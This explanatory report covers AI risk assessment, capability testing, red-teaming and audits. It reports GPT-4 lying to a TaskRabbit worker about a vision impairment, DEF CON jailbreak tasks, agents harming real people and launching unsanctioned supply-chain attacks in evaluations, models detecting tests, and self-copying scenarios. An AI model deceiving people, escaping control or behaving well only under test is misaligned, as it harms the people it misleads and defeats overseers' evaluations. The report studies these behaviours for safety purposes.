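### Risk, impact and conformity

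In its 2023 request for comment, NTIA cited a survey of definitions which found that people may use "risk assessment" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. The terms are still worth separating, along with "conformity assessment", because they can lead to different findings about the same hiring tool:

| Assessment | Question | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What could go wrong, how likely is it and how bad would it be? | The tool misreads foreign qualifications in about 1 in 200 applications |
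| Impact | How would the tool affect particular people and groups? | Recent immigrants would lose the most, and few would know how to appeal |
| Conformity | Does the tool meet a fixed list of requirements? | The vendor has the documents, activity logs and human oversight that the law demands |

A conformity assessment gives the clearest answer, because the assessor works from a list, but it can miss anything the list leaves out. In this example, the tool conforms and still treats immigrants badly. NTIA mentioned the related worry that overly narrow assessments can create a "false sense" of assurance.

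The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but it generally lets the vendor carry out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector.

### Sorting systems by use or by capability

A full assessment takes time, so governments first decide which systems need one. They can sort systems by use or by capability, a choice that had already divided NTIA's commenters. For federal agencies' own AI, the US government chose to sort by use. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, asked for comments on draft rules that set minimum risk management practices for agencies' uses of AI that affect the public's rights or safety (OMB 2023). The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists categories of AI that agencies must presume to have such effects, so officials don't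 have to argue each case from scratch. The EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, in areas including hiring, credit, education and policing.

In April 2025 the Trump administration merged the two American categories into one, "high-impact" AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a law firm's summary, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with "a legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". People could disagree about what counts as a "principal basis". Suppose an agency's recruiters read an AI tool's score for each applicant, look at the application and then follow the score 95% of the time. The agency could say that a person made each decision, even though in practice the score determined nearly all of them.

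Developers favour sorting by capability for their most advanced models, and compute thresholds are a rough version of the same method.

Sorting AI systems by use can underrate the risk of a capable model assigned to a routine task. Suppose an agency buys a leading general-purpose model to tidy meeting minutes. The minutes affect nobody's rights or safety, so the system would escape extra scrutiny. But if the model is also good at finding software flaws, and staff have connected it to the agency's network, an intruder who hijacks it would have a powerful hacking tool inside that network. NIST's advice on priorities has a similar weakness. It suggests that systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may deserve less attention at first. A model that searches public code for security holes would fit that description, though NIST adds that such systems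 can still affect safety later on.

Sorting AI systems by capability can underrate the risk of a simple program that makes important decisions. For example, a formula with twelve weighted inputs might decide which families a child protection officer visits. It can't write code or help anyone make a weapon, so a test for dangerous abilities would find nothing. Yet one badly chosen weight could leave a child in danger or send officers to the wrong homes for years.

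The NTIA report of 2024 tends to favour judging risk by how a system is used. Goodman recommends judging high risk through "holistic assessments tailored to deployment and use contexts", although she also mentions high-risk classes of model. The EU applies both methods. It has a list of uses for finished systems and separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Using both costs more and covers some products twice, but either method alone would miss one of the two systems described above.

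### When the likelihood is a guess

Developers often can't predict how a model will behave outside its tests, so any estimate of likelihood may be very loose.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI tool to process 100,000 claims a year. The agency's experts believe the chance of the tool wrongly stopping someone's payments is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 per claim, so the expected number of these errors is between 100 and 10,000 a year. The agency also knows from years of records that clerks interrupt about 2,000 people's payments annually by mistyping bank details. The harm to each person is the same, and the agency can afford to fix only one of the two problems this year.

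| Chance of a serious error by the tool | Expected errors a year | Which problem is bigger? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Typing mistakes |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Typing mistakes |
| 1 in 50 | 2,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | The AI tool |

An official who wants a single figure might average 100 and 10,000 to get 5,050, and rank the AI tool first. A colleague might prefer 1,000, because it is ten times the lowest estimate and a tenth of the highest, and rank the typing mistakes first. Both choices are defensible, but readers won't see the disagreement if the report gives only one figure.

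The agency would do better to report the whole range and find the error rate at which its decision changes. Here that rate is 1 in 50, so the agency only has to learn whether the true rate is above or below it. Staff could recheck 500 randomly chosen claims by hand, which would take a few weeks. They should expect about 10 serious errors if the rate is 1 in 50, none or one if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 50 if it is 1 in 10. A result near 10 would not settle the question, but most other results would.

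This solution depends on having past cases to check. An agency that wants to know how likely a new model is to help someone make a biological weapon has no large set of past attempts to sample. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show whether it is high or low.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has required risk assessments for longer than most countries. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials began drafting a directive on automated decisions in 2017 and launched it in March 2019, and all new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions by federal institutions, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. It doesn't apply to private companies. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans'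 department and the national police among the bodies that have used the assessment.

The department that plans to use a system fills in an online questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
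| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, deal with precautions such as consultation, data quality checks, privacy protection and ways for people to challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. The main requirements in its April 2023 text were:

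| Level and score | Typical effects | Outside review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Reversible and brief | None | The system may decide | None |
| II (26–50%) | Probably reversible, short-term | One expert | The system may decide | None |
| III (51–75%) | Hard to reverse, ongoing | One expert | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV (76–100%) | Irreversible, perpetual | Two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

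From Level II upwards, when the government refuses someone a benefit, it must also explain how the system contributed to the decision. A department could meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and make senior officials more accountable.

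The questionnaire has a big advantage over NIST's framework because its score leads to specific duties. A department with a Level III system cannot choose to go without a human decision-maker. Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results. The second round can catch changes to the system since officials first described it.

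One weakness of the scoring is that a single point for precautions can change a project's level. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 61 points for precautions, just under 80% of the maximum, it stays at Level III. With 62, it gets the deduction, which lowers its score to about 45% and moves it to Level II. Under the 2023 text, that extra point could therefore have removed the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

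Adding up points can also dilute a severe harm. The areas covering the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together, about 36% of the total, so a system with the worst possible score in both would reach only Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. Real systems would score points in other areas, but a rule that certain irreversible harms always mean Level IV would be safer than relying on those points.

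It is harder to defend the Government of Canada's instruction that officials select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that can't answer questions worth 20 points may score 12 percentage points lower than it should, which could be enough to drop a level. The second round should supply many of the answers that are inevitably missing early in a project. But the first result guides consultation and precautions during development, so missing answers at that stage can reduce the department's workload. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage officials to find the answers.

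Canada's assessments do not cover all the AI systems its government uses. Officials also drew on access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records to compile a first public register.

### Techniques from older industries

NIST tells organisations to estimate likelihood and severity but does not say exactly how. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked to finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for methods, and reviewed ten that companies aiming to build AI with broadly human-level abilities could use to assess catastrophic risks. They warned that these would not be enough without AI-specific tests. Three of the techniques, the Delphi technique, bow tie analysis and the risk matrix, show how much an assessor needs to know.

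In the Delphi technique, a company sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and give their reasons. The company then circulates the answers without names, and the experts may revise their own. This usually takes two to four rounds. If four experts put the benefits tool's error rate near 1 in 1,000 and a fifth expert puts it at 1 in 10 because she has seen the tool misread handwritten dates, the others can weigh her evidence without knowing how senior she is.

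The Delphi technique requires experts who understand the subject and have detailed information about the system. A company might have to show outsiders its plans for a model's design, data and training, which it may be unwilling to do even under a confidentiality agreement. Koessler and Schuett report that Delphi groups usually beat both unstructured discussion and the average of individual guesses on near-term questions. They found only one study of the technique's long-term accuracy, in which participants forecast the future of the American mental health profession over 30 years and got 14 of 18 scenarios right. This result is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it carries over to unprecedented events. Experts may also persuade each other to agree without gaining any new evidence.

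In a bow tie analysis, which doesn't require a probability, the assessor writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls that should prevent the event go between the causes and the event, and controls that should limit the damage go between the event and its consequences. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the event is a model copying itself during training. It might do this because it has access to the training software or persuades a person to give it access. A company could prevent this by isolating the computers from the internet or by requiring several people to approve access. If the model copied itself anyway, the company would need automatic detection of copies and a plan for responding.

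To use a bow tie diagram, the assessor has to know the main causes and whether each control works. The diagram also treats each path from cause to consequence as separate, which can be seriously misleading. If two controls each fail independently 1 time in 100, they will fail together 1 time in 10,000. If both depend on the same tired engineer, they may fail together nearly 1 time in 100. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise against using bow ties for risks that involve complicated interactions, such as competition between companies.

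A risk matrix is a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, each usually divided into three to five levels. Assessors estimate both for every risk, place it in the matching cell, and deal first with the risks that are both most severe and most likely. They must describe all the risks at a similar level of detail for the rankings to be comparable. For example, "The chatbot gives dangerous medical advice" might be rated likely, but if it were split into fifty entries for fifty diseases, each might be rated unlikely and rank lower, even though the overall danger is the same.

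For rare or very uncertain risks, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability, which depends mainly on how good the controls are. This suits AI better, because a company can inspect its own defences even when it cannot say how often someone will attack them. The company still needs a rule for which cells of the risk matrix are acceptable. Koessler and Schuett leave that question open and point out that it is circular, because a company should use risk assessments to decide how much risk to accept, but needs to know how much it accepts before it can finish an assessment.

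### What the companies adopted

Two leading developers soon published their own approaches to assessing risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used safety levels modeled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed the models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities as it trained larger models, and to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

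OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it rated high or lower.

These policies set a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk, which NIST had left out. They also reduced the need to guess at likelihoods, because a company can test whether a model has an ability without knowing how often anyone will misuse it. However, each company chose its own threshold and could change it.

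OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their risk policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its risk scale to two thresholds, high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It also said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was a cautious way to treat an unknown, the opposite of Canada's rule for missing answers. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, offering instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

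The companies have a serious argument for this flexibility, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it also means that a voluntary limit gives outsiders little assurance, because a company can loosen it when competitors take more risks, even if its own model is no less dangerous. Some state laws now require large developers to publish their frameworks, but the companies still write them.

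### Marking one's own work

NIST's framework, Canada's questionnaire and the companies' policies all rely mainly on organisations assessing themselves. The best reason for this is that a developer's staff can see the training data, the abandoned versions and the complaints, and can act before the product exists. In a survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 94% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society said that companies should assess risks before training a model. Only the developer is well placed to do this, because outsiders have no model to test yet.

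Internal review was also more mature than external auditing in 2023. Companies had their own review procedures, while NTIA noted a possible shortage of people qualified to audit AI systems and a lack of adequate standards for them to apply. An engineer who knows what to look for may be more useful than an outsider without that knowledge.

People who assess their own work tend to be lenient, even without lying. If the evidence supports an error rate anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a manager whose bonus depends on the launch can choose a figure near the low end and sincerely defend it. An outside assessor would face the same uncertainty but have less reason to favour the product.

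Public bodies face similar pressure. The White House wants the chief AI officers in federal agencies to be "change agents and AI advocates", but also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. An officer who has spent a year promoting a system will find it awkward to report that it is unsafe. NIST recommends involving independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. Using internal experts is an inexpensive improvement, but they are not fully independent because they work for the same chief executive as the developers.

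Publishing risk assessments would make lenient ones easier to detect, but BSA objects that companies would then assess themselves less thoroughly. Suppose an engineer writes, "This may fail for applicants with disabilities and we haven't had time to check." Her colleagues need to read that sentence, but a lawyer suing the company could use it against the company. If she knows the document will become public, she may leave the sentence out, or the company's lawyers may remove it.

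Engineers may be less candid about risks if their assessments will be published. That is a good reason to protect working notes, but a weaker reason to keep the conclusions secret. Canada requires departments to publish the final results of their assessments, but not every draft. Its fixed questions also leave less room for soothing language, though officials can still pick the most convenient answer. A law can also require companies to send an assessment to a regulator in confidence, which keeps it from competitors and the press. Engineers may still be guarded if the regulator can fine their employer.

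Some details should stay private for security reasons. Koessler and Schuett note that certain bow tie diagrams would need strong protection, because an attacker could learn from them which controls to target. A company could keep those diagrams secret and still publish the level of risk it had decided to accept, the range of its estimates and a general list of the risks it could not measure.

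## Testing behaviour when the inner workings are unknown

To find out whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, a company can give the model a practice network to attack and watch what happens, because it can't find the answer by reading the model's parameters. Much of the AI policy of 2023 relied on tests like this. The companies' promises to the White House, President Biden's order and the developers' own safety policies all referred to them. The methods were far from mature, and in 2024 Goodman still described robust evaluation of AI as an emerging field.

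### The steps of a capability test

A capability test measures whether a model can perform a particular task when the tester tries hard to make it succeed. For example, a developer may want to know whether its new model would help criminals attack small businesses.

1. The tester names the harm precisely enough to recognise it. "Cyber attacks" is too vague, but "a person with no training uses the model to steal a small company's customer files" will do.
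2. She chooses tasks that stand in for the harm, such as finding a flaw in a practice network, writing a program that exploits it, and copying a file without setting off an alarm.
3. She gets the best performance she can out of the model, which specialists call elicitation.
4. She scores the results. A computer can check whether the file arrived, whereas a test of persuasion would need human judges.
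5. She compares the score with a limit that the developer chose beforehand, for instance that success on three of ten practice networks requires stronger safeguards before release.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that evaluation tasks range widely in difficulty. If they are all very hard, a weak model and a model that lacks only one skill will both score zero, so the developer will get no warning before the next model passes.

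Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, is probably the easiest step to do badly. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a criminal who gets round the refusal could get the program. Testers therefore improve the instructions, supply tools such as a web browser, or train the model further on similar tasks. OpenAI studied both an early version of GPT-4 and the released version, because the early one showed the risks with few safety measures in place.

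The scoring rule can also change the result greatly. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 95% on a coding interview for research jobs under pass@100, a rule that counts a question as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. If all the questions were equally hard, a 3% chance of success per attempt would be enough for that score. The rule suits a harm that a criminal can attempt repeatedly in private, but it would make little sense for medical advice, because most patients ask once and act on the answer.

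### Benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with fixed scoring, that anyone can give to different models. Anthropic has one containing 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. This is a fair way to compare two models, but it doesn't show whether either could use the flaws to rob a company whose staff were watching the network. A model may also have read about some of the flaws during training. A capability test can include a benchmark, but the tester starts from the harm and asks what the score implies about it.

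Red-teamers work without a fixed list of tests and follow up whatever looks promising, so they can find risks that someone writing a benchmark in advance would be unlikely to think of. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to examine GPT-4, and one of them connected it to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying compounds and checking suppliers' catalogues. Given a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar chemicals that were for sale. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound. The expert ordered one of the chemicals and received it at home, although the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

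Other experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about weapons. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours without losing accuracy, but many of its answers were too vague or faulty to use.

The number of failures a red team finds depends on the skill and patience of its members. If ten experts find ten failures in a week, the developer still doesn't know how many others remain, or how often an ordinary customer would come across one.

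### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) access to several versions. ARC wanted to find out whether the model could replicate autonomously by acquiring money, renting servers and setting up copies of itself that would keep running if one were switched off.

A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC built a simple program that ran the code GPT-4 wrote and let the model reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested the model on parts of the larger job: sending a deceptive message to a particular person to obtain information, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible plans, hiding its traces, and hiring people for small tasks.

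GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating, but one episode became famous. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half-joking, whether it was a robot. The model's written reasoning, which the worker couldn't see, included the sentence "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

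ARC Evals, the centre's testing team, published a log showing that GPT-4 had human help in this episode, which people often retell as a story about an AI system that hired and deceived a human on its own. When the model encountered another CAPTCHA, it planned to delegate the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced the model's text with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker could solve CAPTCHAs, then let the program continue. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) accordingly describes heavy human support. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie to suit the situation, but it does little to show that the model could run the whole operation alone.

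The negative result was limited because ARC could not train GPT-4 further on the tasks and had no access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, improvements relevant to the weaknesses that had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI also said that ARC would need to test the final model, with ARC's own additional training, before anyone could reliably judge the abilities ARC was testing for, but it released GPT-4 before those tests were done.

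ARC's team, which later became the separate organisation METR, published a fuller study that December. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, with people supervising to prevent real harm. When a model refused a task, the researchers overrode the refusal because they were measuring its ability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that these results did not put an upper limit on the risk, since further training or better surrounding software could produce more competent agents from the same models.

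### Hackers at DEF CON

ARC's test involved a few specialists and one model. In August 2023, organisers at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, ran a much larger test with White House support. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the number of contestants as 2,244. They tested models from eight companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

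Each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. In one task described in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the model played a systems administrator and the contestant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. In another, the contestant had to make the model claim to be a licensed therapist, financial consultant or legal adviser. The organisers matched the tasks to headings in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, using a non-binding White House document as the criteria for a practical test.

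Contestants found many failures, some of which took no technical skill to find. Michigan Public (2023) reported that one contestant posed as a private investigator looking for tips and received detailed advice on secretly tracking someone with Apple AirTags, small devices for finding lost keys. CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

The format favoured quick tricks. The contestants sent about 74 messages each on average, and anyone who tried all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each. Testing a model against an attacker who spends a week gradually steering it into misbehaving would require a different format. The results also can't show how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because the contestants were trying to get such answers. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team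 Challenge* (2024) records that the organisers' full report came out in 2024. By then, several of the companies had released newer models.

DEF CON held a second contest in 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the contest's greater attention to process and rigour, but asked whether companies were also considering ways to attack an AI system that don't depend on the wording of prompts.

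### A plan for testing extreme risks

Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, published their proposal in May 2023. They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which very few existing tests addressed. Their paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

- attacking computer systems
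- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- building new AI systems
- recognising its own situation, including whether it is undergoing a test
- escaping human control and spreading.

The proposal uses capability evaluations to measure what a model can do. To test what it tends to do, Shevlane and colleagues propose alignment evaluations, which look for signs that a model would use its abilities harmfully, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. They expect these to be harder to build. If a model outputs a statement that it does not object to being shut down, that is weak evidence, because it could produce the same statement and still resist. Testers would get better evidence from how it behaves when given a convincing opportunity to avoid shutdown, in many different settings.

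Until such tests exist, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. This rule will also classify useful models as dangerous. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser, and the same skill would be useful to attackers. Shevlane and colleagues would not necessarily keep such a model off the market, but they would demand very strong controls on it. Anthropic now does something similar by selling one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is widely available and blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests, while organisations mostly have to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

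Under the proposed timetable, developers would test smaller models for early warnings before building the full model, repeat the tests during training, and delay or pause the work if the results were bad enough. Regulators could also set a minimum testing period before release, so that developers could not cut testing short to meet a launch date.

In their proposal, Shevlane and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on a published set of test questions about weapons. Developers might also train their models to pass, either deliberately or because the questions had leaked into the training data. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate cheating to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. They suggest keeping some tests private, although private tests are harder for other scientists to check.

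### Governments hire their own testers

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Critics thought it would slow innovation or repeat work that companies already did, according to Eastern Eye. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, says that by February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas the institute had tested over two years, including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

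The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began work at NIST in February 2024. The agreements it signed with developers in May 2026 cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. That matters for elicitation, because officials testing the public version might measure only how well it refuses requests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities.

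Both institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation. Neither can order a company to hold back a model because of a bad result.

The British institute also tests what models do without instructions. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. (In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install.)

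That summer, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, since a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the exercise. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced live monitoring of the tests and tighter limits on internet access, and said it could resume most of the work. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of such harm in 2023, with ARC's messages to the TaskRabbit worker as their example. Cutting an agent off from the internet makes it safer to test but less like the agent a criminal would use.

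### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials of a chatbot and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of such a clean run is:

(1 − p)^n

A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and a chatbot that fails more often has a smaller chance. If there are no failures in 300 trials, statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. For any large number n of trials without a failure, this bound is approximately 3/n.

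The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. For a product with 10 million uses a day, the uncertainty is large:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

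Ruling out a rate of harmful answers above one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a harmful answer. If a person needed one minute to judge each answer, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years full-time. Software can judge the answers faster, but then the tester also has to know how often it overlooks a harmful one.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous abilities, where the bad event is the model succeeding. GPT-4o scored 0% on OpenAI's replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. If those had been 100 independent attempts at one task, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would succeed at least once in 100 further attempts about 95% of the time. GPT-4o also failed a set of machine learning tasks from METR in all ten trials, and the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 26%.

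Trials are often less independent than they look. A tester who writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times has 300 results, but if the scenario determines whether the model fails, she has learned only about as much as she would from 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then nearly 10% instead of 1%, and new scenarios would teach her more than repeats. The British institute has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are good enough.

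### Tests and ordinary use

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. They might not if, for example, a tester draws her 300 questions from last year's customer conversations, all in English, and the developer is about to launch in Brazil. Hostile users are a bigger problem. Suppose one odd sentence, which no customer typed last year, makes the chatbot ignore its safeguards every time. Even a random sample of 3 million old questions would miss it, but thousands of people may use it the day after somebody posts it online. Red-teaming is better suited to finding such a sentence, but it can't supply a failure rate.

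The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as it does elsewhere. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, 3 million clean trials put a bound only on its behaviour in tests. Recent models often voice suspicion that they are being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Pogorelec reported. Suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model would act differently outside a test, but more trials of the same kind can't show whether it would. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to study the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

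When a model's inner workings are unknown, success on a test is easier to interpret than failure. If a model breaks into a practice network unaided, it plainly has the ability, even if nobody can explain how it works. The tester only has to check that no researcher supplied the crucial step and that the practice network was realistic. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

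Failing to find an ability in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it, but how weak depends on the testing. If skilled testers train a model specially for the task, give it hints and a hundred attempts, and it still can't manage the easiest step, a developer could reasonably rely on that result for a while. The developer should rely much less on an afternoon of testing in which the model refused every request.

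### Watching the model after release

A defender of testing can reply that nobody has to settle every question before launch. Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually, monitoring its behaviour, designing new tests based on what the monitoring reveals, and testing again after significant changes. If the evidence shows problems, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model.

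Staged release works well for widely used products. If a developer first opens its chatbot to 1% of an expected 10 million daily uses, it will see 100,000 uses a day and 3 million in a month. That is the sample needed to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, provided that the monitoring catches every failure and the early users resemble the later ones. Because these are real uses, the results are less likely to be misleading if the model behaves differently in tests. Even imperfect monitoring helps. At full scale, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times a day, and monitoring that caught one in five would find about two of them.

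But somebody has to suffer each failure before the developer can learn from it. That may be acceptable for a rude answer or a wrong opening time, which the developer can correct, but not for help with a biological weapon, where the first failure could be a catastrophe. For harms like that, the developer has to rely much more on tests before release and on strong safeguards. Monitoring also requires the developer to see what the model is doing. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and the company can't monitor or withdraw that copy.

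## Designing an audit

NTIA's 2023 notice left most features of an AI audit open. The auditor might work for the company or be independent of it, might see the model's internals or only its outputs, and might publish the report or give it to a regulator. Two honest audits of the same model can reach different conclusions because of these choices.

### What question to ask

The narrowest audit checks a company's own claim. If the hiring vendor advertises that women pass its screen at no less than 0.8 times the men's rate, the auditor counts who passed. An auditor can also apply a legal standard, whether or not the vendor has mentioned it, or ask more broadly whether the tool deserves trust. Goodman's 2024 report for NTIA lists what a broad audit should cover, under five headings:

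| Heading | What it would mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Claims | Does the tool do what the vendor says, in the shops that use it? |
| Acceptable risk | Has the vendor reduced the risks enough for everyone affected, applicants included? |
| Data quality | Do the training and test data come from a known source, and do they resemble today's applicants? |
| Process controls | Does someone outside the development team review the tool, monitor it and fix new problems? |
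| Communication | Are the records good enough to answer the other questions, and do applicants know that software scores them? |

The first item can stand alone as an audit and is the easiest to do. Checking a claim usually gives a yes-or-no answer. A false claim also already has legal consequences, because federal and state consumer protection laws prohibit deceptive claims. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, told NTIA that if auditors can be liable for giving false assurance, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions.

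A claim check is limited because the company chooses the claims. If a vendor advertises only equal pass rates for men and women, the auditor has no claim about disabled applicants to test. A claim can also be true but irrelevant. NTIA's notice cites a 2022 audit of hiring software that predicts applicants' personalities. Alene Rhea and colleagues found that the tests could not be considered valid. The seller of such a test could truthfully say that men and women get the same average score, even if the scores measure nothing useful.

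Auditing against a legal standard prevents the vendor from choosing what is audited, but it covers only the harms that legislators or courts have dealt with. A broad audit can cover the rest, but it requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If the law does not set that level, the auditor has to, and another auditor may set it differently. Goodman argues that every audit should at least be able to check claims about a system's performance, its limits and the company's controls. Audits that go further should ideally use standardised methods that others can repeat.

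### What to examine

Suppose the shop chain replaces its screening tool with a chatbot that interviews applicants and runs on another company's large language model. Mökander and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models* (2023), divide the audit of such a product into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, for instance who decides that a model is ready for release. A model audit tests the language model, and an application audit tests the product built on it, here the chatbot.

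Mökander and colleagues argue that these audits give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them. In this example, even if the developer had excellent procedures and a model that passed every test, the chain might instruct the chatbot to ask women about childcare, and only the application audit would find that. If the model itself rated speakers of regional dialects as less intelligent, an application audit might find the effect, but the chain could not fix the cause. NTIA noted that when several companies share responsibility in this way, the auditor must first decide whose data, models and decisions to examine.

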